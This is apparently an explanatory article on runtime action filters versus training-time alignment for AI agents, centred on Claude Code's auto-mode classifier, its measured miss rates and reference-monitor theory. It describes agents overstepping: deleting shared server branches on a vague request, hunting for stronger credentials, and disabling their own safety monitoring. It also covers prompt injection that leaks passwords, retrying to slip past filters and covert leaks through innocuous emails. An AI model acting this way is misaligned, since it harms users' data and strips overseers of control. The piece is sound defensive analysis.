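# Runtime Guardrails versus Training-Time Alignment in AI Agents

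## Where a safeguard can act on an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result, and chooses again, until the task ends or someone stops it. An agent that goes wrong may delete a database rather than just produce bad text, as a chatbot would, so developers put a good deal of effort into safeguards for agents.

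A safeguard can act before, during or after an AI agent's choice of action. Training-time alignment shapes the choice in advance by training the model until it tends to pick acceptable actions. Steering during operation changes a deployed agent's reasoning without retraining it or blocking its actions, for example through written instructions or a warning inserted into the text it reads. An action filter leaves the model as it is and works outside the agent's reasoning, allowing or blocking each action after the agent has chosen it but before it takes effect.

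How far one of these options can replace another is an open question. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment is necessary but insufficient, because a model can behave well on average and still carry on when someone with authority needs it to stop. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, object that training offers statistical assurance where a roboticist would want a guarantee. Both papers argue for more control at runtime, and neither proposes dropping training. Going through the agent's loop one step at a time helps show what each option could contribute.

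### One turn of the loop

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into one or more language models, a memory, a set of tools, and the environment that the tools reach. Some tools only retrieve information, while others make changes, such as writing files, sending emails, or running commands.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The case appears in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and is adapted from an internal incident log. In the version-control system git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the user's own machine, while others sit on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete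 them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

With some invented detail filled in, the turn that matters runs as follows.

1. The program that runs the agent assembles the context, meaning all the text the model is about to read. This includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and a record of every earlier action and result. By now the record contains a list of branches on the server.
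2. The model reasons. It settles on "no changes for ninety days" as the meaning of "old" and finds fourteen matches. The error enters here, in the unexamined step from "old branches" to "old branches on the server".
3. The model puts out a proposed action: a command to delete all fourteen. So far this is only a piece of text in a fixed format, and every branch still exists.
4. Ordinary software reads the text and executes the command. The branches vanish from the server for the whole team.
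5. The command's output joins the context, and the next turn begins.

Nothing in the command shows that it is wrong. The same command would have been right if the user had written "delete every branch on the server that nobody has touched in ninety days". It is unacceptable here because of the authorization scope, the set of things the user has permitted the agent to change, and a four-word request leaves that scope vague.

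### Three places to intervene

Developers can intervene in the weights before deployment, in the reasoning during operation, or at the proposed action.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine how likely each output is in a given context. A developer who wants fewer deleted branches can train the model on cases where the request is vague and the step irreversible, and reward it for asking first. If the training works, the model never issues the command in step 3. But the developer has to train the model without having seen this codebase, team or user, and the training may not carry over to them.

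Once the agent is running, its context can still change, although its weights are fixed. The operator can add a line to the system prompt telling the agent to confirm before deleting anything that other people use. Software can also insert a warning when it becomes relevant, such as when the list of server branches comes back. Claude Code's auto mode adds a warning when text from a file or web page looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. In each case, the model still determines the next action and may propose the deletion anyway.

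The last opportunity falls between steps 3 and 4. A permission check takes the proposed command and returns either "allow" or "block". The check might be a person clicking a button, a list of fixed rules, or a second language model. It can stop the deletion whether the agent misread the request or followed an instruction that an attacker had planted. (A sandbox acts slightly later: it lets the command run and limits what the command can reach.)

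A block saves the branches but doesn't change the agent's weights, and the agent may well try again. In auto mode, the agent receives the denial in place of the command's output, along with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. The block therefore also steers the agent, because this message becomes part of the context for its next decision.

### The same picture in notation

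Write $h_t$ for the history at turn $t$: the instructions, plus every earlier action and result. The agent is a probability distribution over actions given that history,

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. It has to be a distribution because the same model with the same history may propose the deletion on one run and a question to the user on the next. An action filter is a function of the history and the proposed action:

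$$F(h_t, a_t) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{block}\}.$$

If $F$ returns "allow", the command runs and its output joins the history. If it returns "block", a denial notice joins the history instead. Training changes $\theta$, and steering by text changes $h_t$. The filter leaves both alone at the moment of decision and settles only whether $a_t$ reaches the world. (Some steering methods edit the model's internal activations while it runs. Those alter $\pi$ directly, without touching the stored weights or the text.)

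Ramnauth and colleagues define a stricter ideal, which they take from control theory. An action is admissible in state $s$ only if it leads to a safe state under every possible disturbance $\xi$:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : f(s, a, \xi) \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for all } \xi \in \Xi \,\}.$$

Here $f$ describes how the world responds to an action, and $\Xi$ collects everything that could vary outside the agent's control. For the branch deletion, one such unknown is whether a colleague has kept a copy. If losing work for good counts as unsafe, the deletion is inadmissible as long as there might be no copy, however likely one is. This standard is demanding, and nobody has the true $f$ or the true safe set for a shared codebase. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that practical guardrails rely on learned approximations. A filter can let harm through if it allows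 actions outside the admissible set, and it stops useful work if it blocks actions inside the set.

They also write down what a filtered agent looks like as a distribution. In the notation above,

$$\pi^F(a \mid h) \propto \pi_\theta(a \mid h) \cdot \mathbf{1}[F(h,a) = \text{allow}],$$

which means: set the blocked actions to zero and rescale the rest. Suppose the agent would delete the server branches with probability 0.6, delete some finished local branches with probability 0.3, and ask the user what "old" means with probability 0.1. Block the server deletion, rescale, and the remaining options get 0.75 and 0.25. The agent is still three times as likely to delete something as to ask. If its probability of asking had been zero, no filter of this kind could have produced the question. And if the filter blocks everything the agent might propose, nothing remains to rescale, so the system needs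 a fallback, such as handing the matter to the user.

That formula assumes the agent draws again from an unchanged history, but auto mode writes the denial into the history. The next proposal therefore comes from a different distribution, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{t+1})$, which may put more probability on the question or on some other route to the same deletion, and we can't tell which from the algebra alone.

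### When a safeguard works, and what it acts on

Runtime safeguards can act on an agent's decisions, not only filter its actions, so the distinction between training and runtime is different from the one between decision and action. The system prompt is the clearest example, since it works at runtime and acts on the decision.

| Safeguard | When it works | What it acts on | In the branch example |
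|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Training | Decision | The agent tends not to propose the mass deletion |
| System prompt | Runtime | Decision | A standing instruction to confirm shared deletions makes the proposal less likely |
| Inserted warning | Runtime | Decision | A note beside the branch list points out that other people use these branches |
| Permission check | Runtime | Action | The agent proposes the deletion and the command does not run |

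"Training" refers to when developers make a change, even if the change, such as a trained refusal, takes effect at runtime. No row combines training with action, because before deployment there is no proposed action for a safeguard to act on. Developers do train the models that serve as filters, but this changes the filter's weights, not the agent's.

The difference between steering and permission checks matters when interpreting experiments. If a system prompt fails to stop an agent from deleting things, that is evidence about steering but very little evidence about permission checks, although both work at runtime.

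### From the ethical governor to "guardrails"

Designs that pair a filter with built-in restraint are older than language models. In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech with US Army funding, published a design for an armed robot that would keep to the laws of war. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, recommends both "post facto suppression of unethical behavior" and behaviours that incorporate ethical constraints from the start. A component called the "ethical governor" cancelled or altered any impermissible lethal response after the robot's controller had generated it. The constraints inside the behaviours were meant to keep the controller from generating one at all. Briggs (2010), in a set of course slides titled *Governing Lethal Behavior*, explains these built-in constraints by comparison with James Watt's steam-engine governor: "Don't shovel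 too much coal to begin with!" Arkin's group built the ethical governor and tested it in simulation on an unmanned aircraft, but Arkin described the plan for the behaviours, in a passage that Briggs quotes, as "initial thoughts". The 2007 conclusions, reprinted in Schneier (2008), *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, had already listed that part of the design among the "daunting problems" that remained. Language-model developers built their own filters in the toolkits of 2023. Ramnauth and colleagues describe NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which provides a small language for writing rules about what may enter and leave a conversation; the Guardrails AI library, which checks outputs against a declared format; and Meta's Llama Guard, which classifies prompts and answers by category of harm. These tools mostly checked text. Filters on agents' actions came later, at first in research systems such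 as GuardAgent (2024). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic set August 14, 2026 as the date from which new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with an action filter switched on.

Some authors now use the word "guardrail" for much more than those toolkits. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) say a guardrail can be inside the model through training, around a single agent through prompts, monitors and sandboxes, or at the point where one agent's action takes effect on another. Ramnauth and colleagues also include training in their survey of guardrail approaches, but later in the same paper they reserve the term for a mechanism that keeps every action inside the admissible set. No amount of training meets that definition, and most filters don't meet it either. Li and colleagues use the term only for runtime safeguards that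 monitor and filter.

The papers also group safeguards differently. Li and colleagues separate internal from external control and count activation editing as internal even though it happens at runtime, so their division roughly follows the one between decision and action. Hyland-Wood and colleagues separate "intrinsic" from "external" guardrails, but they class learned classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs as intrinsic, whereas Li and colleagues class them as external. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' claim that intrinsic guardrails give no guarantee therefore applies to some filters as well as to training. The term "action filter" is clumsier than "guardrail" but avoids this ambiguity.

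### Three rates

Comparing safeguards requires counting actions. Suppose the branch-cleaning agent proposes ten in a session, and a reviewer later marks each one as acceptable or not.

| | Proposed action | Reviewer's verdict | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List local branches | Acceptable | Allow |
| 2 | List server branches | Acceptable | Allow |
| 3 | Read the recent change log | Acceptable | Allow |
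| 4 | Delete a finished local branch | Acceptable | Allow |
| 5 | Delete another finished local branch | Acceptable | Block |
| 6 | Delete fourteen server branches by pattern | Unacceptable | Block |
| 7 | Delete one server branch by name | Unacceptable | Allow |
| 8 | List server branches again | Acceptable | Allow |
| 9 | Search configuration files for a more powerful login | Unacceptable | Block |
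| 10 | Write a summary to a local file | Acceptable | Allow |

The proposal rate is the share of proposed actions that are unacceptable, measured before any filter is applied. Here it is 3 in 10. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable proposed actions that the filter allows. Of the three unacceptable actions (lines 6, 7 and 9), the filter allows line 7, so the miss rate is 1 in 3. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable proposed actions that the filter blocks. Of the seven acceptable actions, the filter blocks line 5, so the false-block rate is 1 in 7. Anthropic reports the miss rate and the false-block rate under their usual statistical names, false-negative rate and false-positive rate.

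Thirty percent of the agent's proposed actions were unacceptable, and the filter missed a third of those, so 10% of all proposed actions were both unacceptable and executed (0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1). A developer could easily mistake that 10% for the filter's miss rate, which would understate the miss rate by more than a factor of three.

Training and steering are meant to change the proposal rate. Tuning a filter changes the miss rate and the false-block rate, usually in opposite directions. A filter that blocks all ten lines has a miss rate of zero and a false-block rate of 100%, and one that allows all ten has the reverse. The miss rate also depends on which actions the agent proposes. The filter in the table blocked a mass deletion but allowed a single deletion, so it might have missed every deletion from an agent that proposed only single ones. None of the three rates measures severity, so line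 7 counts once whether the branch held a corrected typo or the only copy of next month's release.

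## How an action filter decides what to block

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and in August it reported 97%. In auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides in the user's place whether to allow an action, and shortcuts keep most actions from reaching it. The previous section's example, the deletion of fourteen server branches, would pass through nearly every part of this system.

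### The path of one command

Ordinary software first compares the command with the user's permission rules, each of which allows a pattern of commands, forbids it, or requires a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, a matching rule usually decides the outcome without the classifier. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule permitting every Python script. Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic acknowledges that they can let through a command with a destructive argument. For example, Git deletes a server branch with a variant of "git push", the command that normally uploads work. If the user had once allowed every command beginning with "git push", the deletion would run without further review. Anthropic offers a setting that sends almost all shell commands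 to the classifier, which delays each one.

If no rule matches, Claude Code next exempts read-only actions, such as searching files, and most edits inside the project directory from the classifier's review. Reading changes nothing, and the user can undo an edit through version control. The exemption avoids delaying routine coding with a model call. An agent could still write a harmful script as a project file, so Anthropic instructs the classifier to assess the script's contents when the agent tries to run it. The branch deletion is neither a read nor a local edit, so it goes to the classifier.

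The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and, by default, Claude Sonnet 5 in late November. In its fast stage it outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. A command that passes runs at once. If the fast stage flags a command, the same model rereads the same text with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason before answering, and then confirms or overturns the flag. Most commands pass the fast stage and skip this reasoning.

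Following its prompt, the classifier checks whether an action matches a block rule, then whether an exception covers it and, if not, whether the user authorized it. In March the default prompt had more than twenty block rules, against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using things the agent had no basis to trust, and bypassing review. By November the list was much longer and more specific. It included force-pushing (overwriting shared history in git), merging a pull request that no human had approved, and deleting a resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The last rule applies to the fourteen branches. None of the exceptions does, since they cover actions such as installing packages that the project already declares.

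The remaining question is whether the user authorized the deletion. A user's message lifts a block only if it directly and specifically describes the action the agent is about to take. "Clean up old branches" describes only a goal, and the agent chose the server, the ninety-day cut-off and the fourteen names. Under the classifier's prompt, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. So the classifier should block the deletion, and Anthropic lists this case among those auto mode is designed to stop.

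The user can still approve a blocked action afterwards, but the approval has to be specific. "You can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't name the branch, and an approval normally covers only one action. No message from the user can override a "hard" rule, such as the default rule against sending data to outside destinations, and an organization can add other hard rules. Users can also add restrictions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes it would otherwise allow. But that restriction exists only as text in the session, so it is lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic therefore recommends a written deny rule for any restriction that has to hold.

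### What the classifier reads, and what it doesn't

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the agent's commands other than read-only lookups. Claude Code strips out the agent's explanations and the results of its commands.

The explanations go because they might be persuasive and wrong. An agent that has wrongly concluded that a branch is its own will write exactly that, and a classifier that read it could inherit the mistake. The results go because attackers can plant text in them. Suppose a file instructs the agent to send the project's passwords to some web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, but it does read a command that sends passwords to an outside address, and nothing the user wrote asks for that. (A separate probe scans results for planted instructions and warns the agent.)

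Anthropic also tried adding the explanations and results to the classifier's input, but this made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more chance to influence the classifier. Showing the classifier only the commands gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see their requests.

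This design can leave the classifier without relevant facts. In the branch example, the list of branches came back as a command result, so the classifier wouldn't know if two of the fourteen belonged to a colleague who still needed them, even if the list showed it. In an example from Anthropic, an agent acts on "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned, and the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. A missing fact can also lead to a block. By default, the classifier stops a forced recursive deletion whose target is a variable with no visible value, and the agent can clear the block by running the command again with the actual path written out.

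Anthropic has filled some of these gaps by having ordinary software fetch the missing facts. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself runs a status check and shows the classifier whether there is any to lose. Auto mode also checks whether a push is going to a public or private destination. These additions weaken the protection only slightly, because an attacker has much less room to plant instructions in a status check than in a web page. But each covers only one kind of command, which someone had to anticipate. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a more general remedy, which is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the filter a report of its effects.

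When an agent hands part of a task to a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's session, so everything the subagent does would look authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the delegated task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. An employee had refused each overeager action, or someone had flagged it afterwards.

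| | False blocks, real commands | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage runs only on commands that the fast stage has flagged, so it can remove blocks but never add any. It can only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate, and what matters is by how much. Write $f_1$ and $m_1$ for the fast stage's false-block and miss rates, $k$ for the share of wrongly flagged commands that the reasoning stage keeps blocked, and $r$ for the share of rightly flagged ones that it releases. The rates for both stages together are

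$$f = f_1 k, \qquad m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\, r.$$

The first two columns give $k \approx 0.05$ and $r \approx 0.11$, so the reasoning stage releases about 95% of the harmless commands that the fast stage had blocked and about 11% of the dangerous ones. Harmless commands are far more common, so by count alone this is a very good trade. Whether it is good overall depends on how much damage the released dangerous commands can do, which the rates don't measure.

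The 17% miss rate is also uncertain. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The false-block rate is much more precise, at about 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 commands. (The fast stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs.) The interval for the miss rate doesn't account for two problems that probably make the measured rate too low. Anthropic tuned the fast stage on the same 52 actions, and the set contains only overeager actions that somebody noticed.

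In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, and its reasoning mentioned the force-push or deletion, but it misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to force-push, or treated one earlier approval as covering a later, similar action. The agent makes the same mistake in the branch example when it reads a vague request as permission for something specific. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

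Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably worse for people who read every prompt carefully. Its next study examined how many people read the prompts carefully.

### Comparison with human approval

For the August 2026 study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and gave them coding sessions in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.) The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

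| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, the number of commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers also got worse as a session went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

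The study is good evidence that people stop reading permission prompts, but weaker evidence about how well auto mode works. The vendor ran it for Anthropic, which sells the product and published the result. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so developers guarding their own data might do better. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also "clearly dangerous" and presumably had little to do with the task at hand. That makes them easy to catch for a filter whose known weakness is mistaking a vague request for consent, so the 11% miss rate doesn't show that the filter had improved since March, when it missed 17%. The study also doesn't give a false-block rate for auto mode in these sessions. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out on his weblog that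 11% is still a lot.

Anthropic also supports the experiment with data from real sessions in May and June 2026. Among sessions flagged for review by its safety systems, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate two-week pilot, Anthropic hardened the classifier against synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

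### After a block

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The agent can then try something else, which keeps false blocks tolerable. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless commands has about a 55% chance of at least one false block ($1 - 0.996^{200}$, if the errors are independent). Long tasks would be nearly impossible if every false block ended the session, but each one usually requires just one retry.

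Retries also give a misguided agent more chances to get an action past the filter. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty would succeed 98% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks a command will probably block a close variant, but retries still need a limit. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

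During an unattended run, the agent may have nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. By late November, it still stopped the blocked action but let the agent keep working. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. That may well be right for most runs, but the change removes the backstop when no person is watching.

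*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing, sets a stricter limit. It allows two retries from the same screen and then ends the run as a failure. Its filter reads the user's instruction, the proposed action and the current screen, so it has the kind of information that auto mode's classifier lacks. The benchmark has 45 tasks that combine ordinary instructions with a trap in the environment. For example, one task asks the agent to clear the user's YouTube history in a browser that also holds other history that should be kept.

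Without a filter, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best filter, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the retry limit ended the other two runs. The filter made one unsafe run safe, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that would have been safe. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The retry limit rarely ended a run because the filter allowed most of the harmful actions. On a sample of 58 actions from the trapped tasks, the filter's labels were correct only 50% of the time (±13 points), compared with 80% across the whole benchmark. Access to the screen didn't help the filter much when the trap looked like a normal part of the task.

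Feedback did better in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also allows two retries and then alerts a person. Its filter turned 30 of the 151 scenarios that an agent had failed into successes, and turned only two of the 429 that the agent had passed into failures. But the agent's failures were mostly failures of competence, such as skipping a required step or leaving out an argument. A message like "missing required parameter" identifies exactly what to fix. The agent can't supply a missing authorization itself, however, and should usually ask the user.

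### Other kinds of filter

Filters differ in what they take in and what they can return.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The action, and any facts the rule's author wrote code to check | Stop, ask the user, run a preset action, or make the agent reconsider |
| Trained classifier | The action and some context, encoded as numbers | A score, which a threshold turns into allow or block |
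| Reasoning model | The request, the action and other text or images | Allow or block, usually with a reason |
| Predictive filter | The state of the world and the action | The original action or a safer substitute |

**Fixed rules.** *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule fires before any bank transfer and asks the user if the recipient is not a family member. Rules add only milliseconds, and anyone can read them to find out why they fired. With rules in place, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

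The rules did nearly as well on risky code. They flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%), excluding two categories where the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. They had also written the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the rule language can express the right rules, but not that someone would think of them in advance. When the language model o1 wrote the rules from examples, they caught 87% of risky programs it hadn't seen. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used three AgentSpec rules, covering file deletion, outgoing data and system files. None of them is aimed at an agent that quietly rewrites its own goal.

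A **trained classifier** learns to separate acceptable from unacceptable actions from labelled examples, so nobody has to write the rules, but it may misjudge ordinary work. In *Parallax* (2026), a system that applied such a classifier to every type of action blocked 18 of 50 legitimate development actions. When the system sent the error-prone types to a reasoning model instead, it blocked none of the 50, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Auto mode's fast stage does a similar job with a general language model and a prompt, and it also relies on a slower stage to correct false alarms.

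**Reasoning models** can handle a rule written in plain language and a request that nobody foresaw, which is why auto mode uses one to judge consent. Their quality varies considerably with the model and the setting. On OSGuard's 324 single actions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose the right label 80% of the time, GPT 5.1 63% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60%. A filter's score on one benchmark is also a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. DeAction, which wraps Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its own procedure, scored 84% on the benchmark its developers built but only 58% on OSGuard.

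**Predictive filters.** Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrow a method from control theory, where stopping is often no answer: a car about to hit something needs to steer. Let $\ell(s)$ measure how far state $s$ is from failure, with negative values meaning that failure has occurred. The value of a situation $z$ is the best margin that any policy $\pi$ could keep from then on,

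$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t),$$

and $Q(z,a)$ is the same quantity if the agent takes action $a$ first. The filter lets $a$ through if $Q(z,a)$ is positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest $Q$.

One test shows the benefit of looking ahead. A shopping agent had seven items worth $469.89 in its cart, a budget of $50, and time to remove five of them. It removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a filter that checked only the next step would have allowed it. But after the third removal, the two cheapest items left cost $50.99 together, so removing two more items could not bring the cart within budget. The agent reached the checkout with a total of $118.98. With the predictive filter, different items stayed in the cart and the final total was $40.94.

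In simulated driving, Pandya and colleagues compared their predictive filter with a classifier trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The classifier had the lowest crash rate, but only because it halted the simulation, and the car reached its goal no more often than with no filter. Adding a recovery policy to the classifier barely helped, because by the time it predicted a crash there was often no safe move left. The predictive filter gave the highest success rate with all three agents they tested. But when it drove by itself, it recognized only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

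The method needs a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that reports real outcomes, as in a driving game. A team's shared code has neither, and whether losing a branch counts as a failure depends on who still wanted it. For the branch deletion, a more realistic substitute is a preset action, which AgentSpec allows. The action could list the fourteen branches and ask the user which to delete, but someone would have to write that rule before the agent proposed the command.

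## What an action filter can and cannot catch

An action filter can block an action whatever the agent's reason for proposing it. A rule against deleting branches on the server stops the deletion whether it comes from overeagerness, a misreading, planted instructions or a goal that the agent's developers never intended. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) uses this advantage to design a control layer for cloud infrastructure whose safety guarantees don't depend on the model's alignment. In the paper's benchmark, fixed policies stopped 93% of the unsafe requests, and a check of each request against the model's stated justification stopped the rest. But the guarantees hold only if every change to the system passes through the control layer, and they cover only what the policies forbid.

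### The reference monitor

Computer-security researchers worked out the conditions for this kind of guarantee more than fifty years ago. Weissman (1969), in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, wanted the security mechanism separated from the rest of the system so that people could check that it was correct. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, introduced the reference monitor, a component that checks attempts by people or programs to use files and other resources. It has to meet three conditions: every attempt goes through it, the programs it monitors can't change it, and it is simple enough for people to check. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the first and third conditions into general design principles, "complete mediation" and "economy of mechanism".

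Filters for AI agents can fail any of these conditions. Some actions never reach the filter, as the measurements below show. An agent that can run code may also be able to access its own safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring").

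A short list of fixed deny rules is simple enough for a person to read in a few minutes and test one by one. Nobody can inspect the weights of a language-model classifier, such as the one in auto mode, this way, so developers have to estimate its miss rate from samples. The certainty described at the start of this section therefore applies only to fixed rules, and only for actions that the rule writers managed to describe.

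### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Even a filter that meets all three conditions and never misjudges an action can't enforce every policy. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and halting it before any step that would break the policy.

Such a monitor sees one run at a time, and only the part that has already happened plus the next step. It can't know whether the program will later make up for something, because the program might stop first. So it has to treat a partial run as acceptable or not as it stands. Write $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma_{\le i}$ for its first $i$ actions, and $\hat P(\sigma)$ for the statement that the run is acceptable. Schneider proved that the monitor can enforce a policy only if

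$$\neg \hat P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \neg \hat P(\sigma_{\le i}\,\tau),$$

which means that every unacceptable run contains a point after which no continuation $\tau$ can rescue it. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property and usually paraphrase it as "nothing bad happens". "Never delete a branch on the server" is one, because a run that breaks it is beyond rescue from the moment of the deletion.

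Auto mode refuses an action and lets the agent continue, whereas this monitor halts the program. Schneider considered the first approach too and found that it doesn't make any more policies enforceable. A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, such as "no user waits longer than ten seconds", because it can't stop time from passing, but it could enforce a limit of ten program steps.

An agent that does nothing satisfies any sensible safety property. A filter that blocks every action is therefore perfect by this standard, and no safety property can require the agent to do its job.

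### Two permitted actions and a forbidden sequence

Suppose a company's personnel agent may read a confidential salary file and may send email, but must not send email after reading the file. A list of permitted actions can't express this, because both actions are on the list. Schneider uses almost the same policy to introduce the security automaton, a state machine that tracks relevant past actions. For this policy it needs only two states, one for before the agent reads the file and one for after.

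| Current state | Agent proposes reading the file | Agent proposes an email | Agent proposes anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| File not yet read | Allow, and switch to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Block | Allow |

Say the agent emails a manager to ask which month's figures she wants, reads the salary file, drafts a summary, and then tries to email the manager again. The automaton allows the first email and blocks the second, and would do so even if the two were identical. In the notation of the first section, the filter $F(h_t, a_t)$ needs only one bit of the history $h_t$, which records whether the agent has read the file.

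Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, generalize this into what they call policies on paths, where a path is the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far. In the notation used here, each policy is a function

$$g(A, h_t, a_t, \Sigma) \in [0,1]$$

that gives the probability that an action would violate the policy. $A$ identifies the agent, and $\Sigma$ is a record shared by all of an organization's agents. Ordinary access control is the special case that looks only at the agent's identity and the type of action. A policy on paths can also give graded answers. If the organization rates data from 0 to 10 and the agent has read a file rated 8, an external email might score 0.8, and the organization decides at what score to block it or ask a person.

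The shared record matters when agents delegate. The personnel agent could read the salary file and pass the figures to a scheduling agent, which then sends the email. If each agent has its own two-state automaton, neither automaton blocks anything, because the personnel agent never sends and the scheduling agent never opens the file. An automaton that uses the shared record can catch the sequence.

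Kaptein and colleagues combine the probabilities $g_j$ that an action violates each policy into one score, $1 - \prod_j (1 - g_j)$, so an email that scores 0.8 on one policy and 0.5 on another gets 0.9 overall. This formula is correct only if the violations are independent, and violations of two policies by the same email usually aren't. The paper offers a framework without experiments, so it doesn't show how well organizations could estimate these probabilities.

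### Leaks that no single run reveals

The two-state automaton would also block an email that says "running five minutes late", although the company presumably only wants to keep salary information from leaving. According to Schneider, this is unavoidable. A monitor meant to prevent information leaks enforces a stricter policy that also rules out some harmless behaviour.

One run may not show whether a leak occurred. Suppose the agent reads a list of planned layoffs and then emails a colleague, "Let's meet at four." If it would have proposed four o'clock whatever the list contained, the email reveals nothing. If it proposes three when there are no layoffs and four when there are, a colleague who knows this learns that layoffs are planned. The actual run looks the same in both cases.

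To rule out the leak, one has to compare runs. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all runs the agent could produce, $\text{pub}(\sigma)$ everything the agent received in run $\sigma$ apart from the confidential file, and $\text{mail}(\sigma)$ the emails it sent. For an agent that always responds to the same input in the same way, the policy is

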